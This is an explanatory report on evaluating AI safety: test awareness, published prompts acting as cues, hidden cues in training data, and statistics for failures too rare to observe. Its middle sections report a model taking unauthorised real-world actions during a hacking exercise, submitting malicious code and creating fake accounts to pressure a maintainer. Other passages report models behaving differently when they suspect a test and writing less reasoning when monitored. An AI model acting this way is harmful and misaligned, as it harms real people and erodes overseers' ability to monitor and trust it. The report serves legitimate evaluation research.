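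The 96% figure comes from a real test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. AISI's own summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), presents its findings as evidence that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

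To find out whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour, an evaluator needs a matched pair of scenarios in which only the sign of a test differs. Comparing the runs in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't isn't enough. The scenarios that look most artificial may also offer the best opportunity to misbehave, and the model may suspect a test without writing it down.

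In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied how models respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its safety results. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed them substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

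They also compared how the models behaved in tests and in similar situations during real use. All six behaved worse in tests, the opposite of what one would expect. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged a test's purpose. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill might ignore a warning in order to finish the task, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Test awareness can therefore bias a result in either direction, so an evaluator needs to know both whether the model suspects a test and what it thinks is being tested.

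### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, a model's beliefs about its test had consequences outside the test. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, its usual safeguards against hacking were off, and in nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

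Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", so it may have attacked only because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation at the institute by replaying the incident with altered facts. During a long task, a model keeps a summary of its earlier work. When Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, the researchers inserted up to 16 clarifications into this summary, saying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the responses to its actions, so that nothing reached the real internet.

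With about four of the clarifications in place, Mythos 5 would say more often than not, if asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to three runs in 25. This was a failure to adapt, in the sense used earlier for facts about users, because the model barely responded to a fact that should have changed its behaviour completely.

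So the mistaken belief is not a sufficient explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 was instead using motivated reasoning, accepting bad arguments because they let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. It sometimes treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it was released that year. None of the clearly invalid arguments supported the view that the maintainer was real.

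If this is right, what a model writes about being in a test can be an excuse for its behaviour rather than the cause, so an evaluator shouldn't dismiss an attack just because the model said nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its real work inside the company, so the same excuse could arise in ordinary use.

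The evidence for motivated reasoning is indirect, because the researchers could not see how Anthropic had trained the model and had to rely on its reasoning and its answers to questions. A model may also give less weight to an instruction in a summary than to one directly from a user. But neither point explains why the attacks continued after the model had the facts it needed to recognise the harm.

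### Why did the newer models attack less?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

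Anthropic's newer models look much safer than Mythos 5, but their written reasoning also mentioned the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 mentioned it in only 2% of runs. The newer models might behave better because of better training or because they detect when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that their results can't settle the question.

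GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked more often than it would on the real internet because it thought nobody could get hurt. Even so, the attacks were outside its instructions, and Mythos 5's behaviour in the replays is a reason not to assume that GPT-6 Astra would have held back if it had known the victim was real.

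A better experiment would vary the strength of the signs of a test in otherwise identical scenarios. If Opus 5.5 still never attacked when the scenario was realistic enough that it rarely suspected a test, training would be the better explanation. If the attacks returned as its suspicion fell, their earlier absence would be largely due to that suspicion.

A lower rate isn't always due to a model's restraint either. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to complete an attack, their reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The other models' reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring because it might have completed a slightly easier attack.

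### Published test prompts

A well-known test prompt can also become a cue. Once researchers publish a prompt, copies of it can end up in later models' training data. Those models may then behave differently on that prompt than on other requests of the same kind.

Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published a scenario to test whether a model would help with insider trading when under pressure. Meta's Llama 3.3 helped in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but in only about 1% with much shorter versions that meant the same thing. Qwen 3 never helped when given the much shorter versions, but helped about 30% of the time when given versions only slightly shorter than the original. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version.

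Testing Llama 3.3 only with the published prompt would make it seem much more likely to help with insider trading than it usually is. Its developer would be unlucky that the test used a wording on which the model does unusually badly. It is less clear whether the model does badly because the prompt was published. Other versions of about the same length also produced high rates of such help, so the cue may be the prompt's length or the amount of pressure it describes. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing copies of a model trained with and without the published text.

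Learning from published texts about evaluation procedures can also make a model look safer than it is. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes models that refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks after learning from such texts, and takes this as a sign that test awareness can inflate measured safety. The models might instead have become more cautious in general, in which case their better scores would be deserved. Comparing their refusal rates on benchmark questions and on new questions of the same kind would help distinguish the two explanations.

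An evaluator can reduce both problems by keeping some prompts private, writing several versions of each, and replacing them once they become public. Running the published prompts alongside the private ones is also useful, because a large difference in a model's performance between the two sets reveals a cue that would otherwise have distorted the results.

### Looking for cues nobody suspects

Matched pairs can test a suspected cue, but someone has to suspect it first. Suspicions can come from the training data, automated tests or the model's internal workings.

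A developer can search the training data for groups of examples that share an unusual feature. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the cues all resembled something in the training, which is a good reason to look there. The researchers also mention a 2026 study by Murray and colleagues, which traced unintended behaviours in leading models to differences in the format and style of their training data. If B's developer found a few thousand examples in a distinctive code template, a natural next step would be to try an ordinary request in that template.

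But searching only for harmful examples could miss a lot. In the Hitler experiment, one training answer gave Wagner as a favourite composer, which is harmless by itself. The problem came from what the 90 answers had in common, and a filter that judged them one at a time would probably have passed them all. A search for shared formatting would have done better, because all 90 questions used the same unusual instruction. Even then, the developer might not have predicted that an instruction with the opposite meaning would also work as a cue. Outside evaluators usually can't search the training data because they don't have access to it.

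Automated auditing doesn't need the training data. One language model, the auditor, invents situations and plays the user and the software, while the model under test responds. The auditor or another model then reads the records and marks bad behaviour. The 100 hacking exercises worked this way, using a version of a tool called Petri with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. An auditor can try far more situations than a person could write, and it can follow up anything odd with a matched pair.

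The auditor is still limited by what it tends to think of, so it might never send a request in B's template unless something prompted it to. The situations it creates may also look artificial, as they did to GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects an audit, running more audits of the same kind won't show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

Examining a model's internals can reveal suspicion that the model never puts into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looks for such suspicion. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews the record of an audit. A judging model then scores, from 1 to 10, how strongly that activity suggests awareness of a test. A score of 6 or more means the awareness seems connected to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more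 in 43% of audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This figure doesn't contradict the institute's 96%, because the two tests used different situations and measured different things. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a connection between awareness and a choice could mean that the model refused to steal a password or only that it phrased a reply more carefully. Researchers who can find the internal signal for test awareness could weaken it and rerun the same situation, and the two runs would then be a matched pair for test awareness.

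A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internals, but it is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. A model may therefore suspect a test even if its reasoning never mentions one.

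These methods work best together. Oddly formatted training examples, a strange audit result, or an unexpected pattern of internal activity can suggest a cue. A matched-pair test can then show whether the cue affects behaviour, and by how much.

### When a search finds nothing

How reassuring a failed search is depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a model has a cue of a certain kind, and c the chance that the search would find it if it were there. If the search finds nothing, and never reports a cue that isn't there, the probability falls to:

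p × (1 − c) / (1 − p × c)

Suppose A's developer starts with a 20% probability that A has a flaw like B's. If the search would catch 80% of such flaws, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. If it would catch only 10%, the probability falls only to about 18%. A buyer therefore learns very little from hearing that a search was long and expensive unless the developer also estimates c, the share of such flaws the search would catch.

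Evaluators can estimate c by planting cues in copies of the model and asking a team that doesn't know what the cues are to find them. If the team finds eight out of ten, c is about 80% for cues like those. It is probably lower for cues that arise by accident, because people tend to plant cues that other people would think of. For example, few evaluators would have guessed that a set of recipes could make a model give worse advice to someone on a fishing trip.

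Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed if it appears everywhere. For misalignment that depends on context, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The distinction is sensible because almost any test can reveal a flaw that appears everywhere, while a flaw that depends on a cue shows up only if the test includes the cue.

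A failed search also applies only to the model the developer searched. Further training can add a cue, and a new tool or system prompt can expose the model to one that could not reach it before. If the developer of A retrains it on a new collection of customer emails, the old search does not cover cues in those emails, but the developer can start the next search there.

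## Estimating failures too rare to show up in a test

An evaluator may test an assistant and search it for cues without seeing it fail. If the evaluator drew 1,000 inputs at random from the requests the assistant will receive, and every answer was safe, that result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, though the rate may not be zero. To learn about failures rarer than that limit, the evaluator has to measure how close the safe answers came to failing, or make failures artificially common and adjust the estimate to account for that.

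### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a request drawn at random has a chance π of causing a failure. Then n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − π)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on medical trials, derives it like this:

(1 − π)^n = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

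For n = 1,000, the bound is 0.3%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the bound at 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If assistant A passed a test of 1,000 prompts drawn from real requests, its developer could estimate that it gives no more than about 3,000 unsafe answers per million requests. That limit is far above the true rates of B and C, which are 200 and 100 per million. The test B and C actually passed contained no code templates, but they would probably have passed one drawn from real requests too. B would have passed with probability (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.82, and C with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

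It would take about 15,000 clean answers to bring the bound down to B's failure rate, and about 30,000 for C's. Measuring a failure rate takes more answers than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that plain sampling needs about ten million answers to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate.

OpenAI's simulated deployments have the same limit. Before GPT-5.4's results came in, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT conversations, the lowest rate they expected to detect. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 30,000 cases.

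The bound also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that "zero events detected" doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a judging model catches only half of all leaks, the bound after 1,000 answers with no reported leak is about 0.6%.

The bound is not a best guess of the failure rate, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as one out of caution can backfire. Suppose a company is choosing between an assistant with 1,000 clean answers and a clerk who leaks something in 0.2% of cases. If the company treats the assistant's rate as 0.3%, it will choose the clerk, although the assistant may well be safer. They recommend basing the prior, the starting estimate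 of how likely each rate is, on what is already known. A company that claims to know nothing must still choose a prior, because there are several standard ways to express ignorance. Two of them, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, put the chance that the assistant's next answer fails at about 0.1% and 0.05% respectively.

### Forecasting from answers that nearly failed

A test that records only whether each answer failed throws away useful information. One request might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a leak and another a 1 in a billion chance, but both will almost certainly look safe if the evaluator tries them once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, instead measure this chance, the elicitation probability p, for each request. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value among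 many more requests. The method has four steps:

1. Measure p for each test request.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the share of all requests that would score higher, from its rank in the test. Then fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because fewer requests reach the higher scores.
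4. Extend the line to the score that only one request in n should exceed, where n is the number of requests expected in use.

Call that score Q(n). Since S is 1/n at that point, the line gives:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The last line in the paper has log n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which tested the method, gives the formula with a plus sign. The score Q converts back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

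Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 requests and never sees a failure. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, and the tenth highest is one in a million. Ten requests in 1,000 is one in 100, so the tenth highest shows roughly what to expect as the highest among 100 requests. If the other eight values lie on the line between these two, then a is about −5.68 and b about −19.5, and the forecasts are:

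| Number of requests | log n | Score of the worst request | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 11.51 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in requests raises the score by 0.41, which divides −log p by 1.5. With the sign of b as printed in the formula, the forecast for 10,000 requests would be over 99% instead of 0.2%.

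Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many random quantities, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three standard distributions. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S becomes a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues suggest why elicitation scores might be of this kind, by analogy with how a model's errors shrink as its training grows, but they don't prove it. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the tail of an ordinary bell curve isn't straight on this scale. If high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, the forecast will be too low.

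### Worst-query risk and aggregate risk

The forecast in the table is of the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n requests. Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when each request gets one answer:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

C shows why an evaluator needs both worst-query risk and aggregate risk. Every request to C has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, so C's worst-query risk stays at 0.01% however many requests arrive. But its aggregate risk is 63% for 10,000 requests and almost 100% for 100,000. B's worst-query risk rises to 100% as soon as one request uses the template.

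In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 requests has a 1.7% chance of producing a failure, but the aggregate risk is roughly 10% because the smaller chances from many other requests add up. Worst-query risk is the better guide if an attacker can find the worst request and send it repeatedly. Aggregate risk is more useful to a company that wants to know how likely a leak is during the year.

### How accurate the forecasts were

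Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. Sampling thousands of answers to every request would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments they used the probability that the tested model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate exactly without sampling. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

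The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The simpler method probably does worse because most of the scores it uses come from ordinary requests, which may be a poor guide to the worst ones.

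The average error, though, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, those off by more than a factor of ten must typically have been off by more than a factor of 2,000. The forecasts also depend on only ten requests, so a different random test can give a noticeably different line.

A smaller experiment measured something closer to real harm. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of dangerous information. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This is encouraging, but they never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion would mean extrapolating much further than anyone has checked.

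### When a kind of request is missing from the test

The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues leave open what happens when they don't, and B's template shows how badly the forecast can then fail.

B never leaks on prompts without the template, so every elicitation probability is zero, no score is finite, and there is no line to fit. Suppose another version of B had the small leak probabilities from the worked example on ordinary requests. The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 requests would be 1.7%. But about 20 of those requests would use the template, and this version would leak on every one of them, so the true risk would be 100%. The ten highest scores couldn't be used to predict this, because the template's effect is unrelated to how B handles ordinary requests.

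Drawing the test from real requests is not enough, because there is still an 82% chance that 1,000 of them include no template, which leaves the forecast just as wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore also require the test to include the kinds of request that will score highest in use. The method works best when the chance of failure rises gradually from one request to the next, and it doesn't work when failures come from a rare kind of request that behaves differently from the rest.

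They also found large errors with real prompts. They took prompts labelled as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, although it was for a set only eight times the size of the test. These errors are much larger than those of Jones and colleagues, whose requests for each substance all came from one set of instructions to one model and were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

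Schwarzer and Niekum addressed this by training the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, measured the forecast's error, and adjusted the model to reduce it. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. But a more predictable model isn't necessarily safer. When they left out a safeguard, the forecasts improved but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

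This training also needs examples of the rare requests. B's developer would have to include the template in the training prompts, and a developer who knew to do that could simply train B not to leak.

### Making rare failures common

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make failures more common and then correct for the increase. Suppose a developer alters a copy of C so that it leaks in 10% of its answers instead of 0.01%. A sample of 500 answers from the copy should contain about 50 leaks. Each leak is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from C, so it counts as a thousandth of a leak. The estimate for C is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001, which matches C's true rate of 0.01%. A sample of 500 answers from C itself would probably have contained no leaks.

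In general, write P(x) for the probability that the original model gives answer x, and R(x) for the probability that the altered copy gives it. With k answers sampled from the copy, the estimate is:

(1/k) × the sum of P(x) / R(x) over the harmful answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made such copies by changing the internal activity of five small open models so that they refused less. The unaltered Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. With the altered copies, they could estimate the elicitation probabilities using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

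They then used these estimates to accurately forecast the worst-query risk on requests they had held back. But the test was easy, because they had made 25 rewordings of each request and split them at random, so nearly every held-back request closely resembled some they had measured.

The altered copy has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the term under-coverage for when the copy rarely or never produces some of the original's failures. If C leaks phone lists and payrolls equally often, but the copy leaks phone lists freely and payrolls hardly ever, a sample from the copy will probably contain only phone lists. The estimate will be about half the true rate, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample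 from the original model instead of a copy. They start many answers, pause regularly, and spend more of their sampling on the unfinished answers that look most likely to become harmful.

Causing failures on purpose can be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum note, and few people would want an altered copy of a model that is good at hacking. Forecasting from near misses is safer because it needs no actual failures.

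### Searching the inputs

The methods for making failures common mostly keep the request fixed and vary the answer, which suits a flaw like C's. For a flaw like B's, the evaluator has to estimate how often a bad input arrives. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, is early work on this problem. Wu and Hilton took three very small language models and asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They ran each model on about four billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then tested how well each method could estimate those between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 using only 65,536 runs.

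One group of methods used importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token and then corrected the estimate for the search. The better method in the other group, which did no such search, split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs. This turned 65,536 real cases into over four billion artificial ones, but it assumed that the two parts vary independently. Both groups did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

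Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this comparison had made importance sampling look better than it was. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on which mistakes matter most. The recombining method tends to overestimate, which is a drawback if false alarms are a serious problem but an advantage if missing a catastrophe would be much worse.

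Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search for failing inputs. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. No search will find an input with a chosen hash, but we can easily calculate how rare such inputs are by treating the hash as random. Similarly, no search will find the number that makes D fail, but somebody who understood D's internal workings might see that it reacts to one particular 300-digit number, and put the chance of typing it at random at about 1 in 10^300.

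Real failures may be easier to find because they often cluster. Kim and colleagues gave three language models thousands of versions of simple maths problems, changing only the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. Their method identifies which values cause failures and tests those more often, again correcting for the oversampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer answers than uniform sampling. But it can't identify those values until a failure has occurred, and Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare. An evaluator using the method on B would still have to find the template first.

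These methods for searching inputs work on a commercial model only if the evaluator can see inside it or describe the possible inputs exactly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's answers. It generates random prompts, keeps the ones with the worst answers, varies them, and repeats the process, requiring worse answers each time. If a tenth of the prompts meet the requirement at each of four stages, the final behaviour has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The paper uses this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 prompts. Because a mathematical formula chose those prompts, the results are useful for comparing models but don't show how often real users would see the behaviour.

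*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier estimates of rare failures have no guarantee of accuracy, and proposes bounds that have one. For now, an evaluator should report the simple zero-failure bound beside any forecast. The bound is much less precise than a forecast, but it holds whatever the shape of the tail, as long as the draws are random and the evaluator notices every failure.

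### What the estimates add to the question of luck

All these methods measure how likely failures are rather than how close they are, but they can supply some of the numbers used in the density reading. For example, the elicitation probability of a request is the density of failures in the nearest band, where the input stays the same and only the sampling changes.

For the next band, the evaluator can sample from the requests that one user could easily have sent. A thousand random requests from the programmer would include about 100 templates, enough to reveal B's flaw. A thousand from the person with the phone would include none, so the upper bound on B's failure rate for that person would be 0.3%.

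The more distant bands are harder to estimate because no sample of current requests would show how soon somebody will factor D's number or introduce a new template. The evaluator has to judge that separately.

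## Reading the record and giving a verdict

An evaluator may have tens of thousands of answers from an assistant, none of them harmful, but someone still has to decide what that record means. Research on hurricanes and the history of the space shuttle suggest that people trust clean records too much, even when those records contain signs of danger.

### Near misses that reassure

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by chance, didn't. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose project had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager who had narrowly escaped failure much like the one who had succeeded. In a further experiment, two groups saw the same data about failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. That group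 felt safer and took more risks.

The same thing happens when people imagine that their own home is at stake. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), participants decided whether to insure a newly bought house against flooding. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes three groups among the roughly 100 participants, some of whom were MBA students and others people with a particular interest in risk. One group heard nothing about earlier storms, another heard of a near miss the year before, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who had heard of near misses were less likely to buy insurance. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, this was true of risk experts as well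 as the general public.

The participants might have been reasoning sensibly, since a house that has escaped three storms may be in a good spot. To test this, Dillon and colleagues ran a second study, on hurricane evacuation, and varied the stated probability of damage. Once people know that probability, an earlier lucky escape shouldn't change their decision much, but news of a near miss still made them less willing to leave. In *Close encounters*, Dillon suggests that a near miss changes how dangerous a storm feels, not how likely people think damage is.

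How people interpret a near miss strongly affects the risks they take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur later took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precautions. Dillon calls the first kind resilient and the second vulnerable, though the same event can be either, depending on how someone describes it.

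*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) compared both kinds of near miss with no news at all. People who heard of a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who heard nothing or people who heard of a near miss with obvious damage. Hearing of a harmless near miss also made people more optimistic in general, which partly explained their choices. These results don't show whether mentioning the damage makes people unusually careful or only cancels the false reassurance.

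Most of these decisions were imaginary, and the effect may be weaker in real life. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. The wasted trip played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

An assistant can have near misses too. Suppose the programmer asks B for a customer list in the code template, and B attaches the payroll to an email going outside the company. The mail server rejects the email because the attachment is slightly too large, so the test record shows no leak. The developer could report that the company's systems prevented a leak, or that a slightly smaller file would have gone out. Both reports are accurate, but a buyer would learn only from the second how small a change would have caused a leak.

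An evaluator should therefore list near misses separately from ordinary safe answers and note what stopped each one. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) classifies near misses in computer security by whether a person or a technical system prevented the harm, and whether they did so by acting or by not acting. One example is the 2016 Bangladesh Bank heist, in which thieves tried to steal nearly a billion dollars with fraudulent payment instructions. An employee at Deutsche Bank noticed that "foundation" was misspelled as "fandation" and asked about it, which prevented further losses of about $850 million to $870 million. The employee deserves credit for being alert, but the catch also depended on the thieves' spelling mistake, which banks can't rely on in future attacks.

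van Steen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which investors valued companies more highly after a near miss with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) than when there had been no attack. This could be reasonable if the defences worked as planned and would work again. If a misspelling saved the company, the investors had it backwards.

Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. That is a good reason to investigate near misses, but it doesn't show how dangerous a given one is. Near misses might be almost as common in projects that end well, where nobody goes back to count them.

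### Earlier survival as proof of safety

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Gas had also eroded O-rings on earlier flights, and officials took the success of those flights as evidence that it was safe to fly again. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compares this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is no reason to expect to survive the second.

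On one flight the erosion had gone a third of the way through the ring's radius, and in an experiment the ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials even concluded from this that there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman replies that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor at all, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack. Likewise, if B put a third of the payroll into a reply, it would be wrong to say that B had a safety margin against leaking all of it.

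NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. All 24 flights before the Challenger accident had returned safely, a record that was almost certain under the managers' figure and had a 79% chance under the engineers'. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is therefore about 1.3 to 1 in the managers' favour. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should have favoured the managers' figure by only 1.3 to 1 after seeing that record. The O-ring erosion on some of those flights was much stronger evidence against the managers' figure, because joints that worked as designed would not have eroded the rings.

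But Feynman did give weight to some good records. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. Feynman accepted that the engineers had probably solved many of the early problems, but he still assumed at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

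### Learning from good behaviour

Carlsmith complains about the opposite mistake. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Carlsmith notes that people worried about AI often take such incidents as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't take the absence of more of them as evidence that it is easy. With unfamiliar inputs, they likewise count the cases where a model behaves badly and ignore those where it behaves well. If you learn from the bad cases, you should learn from the good ones too, though it is fair to mention a bad case merely to illustrate a view you already hold. Carlsmith takes some hope from how well current models behave in new situations, although he thinks casual comfort is premature.

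The logic is sound, but the two kinds of evidence aren't equally strong. Suppose a badly aligned model has a 10% chance of causing a public scandal each month, and a well-aligned one has a 1% chance. A scandal favours bad alignment by 10 to 1. A quiet month favours good alignment by 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. About two years of quiet months would balance one scandal. People who remember the scandals and forget the quiet months make only a small mistake for each month they forget.

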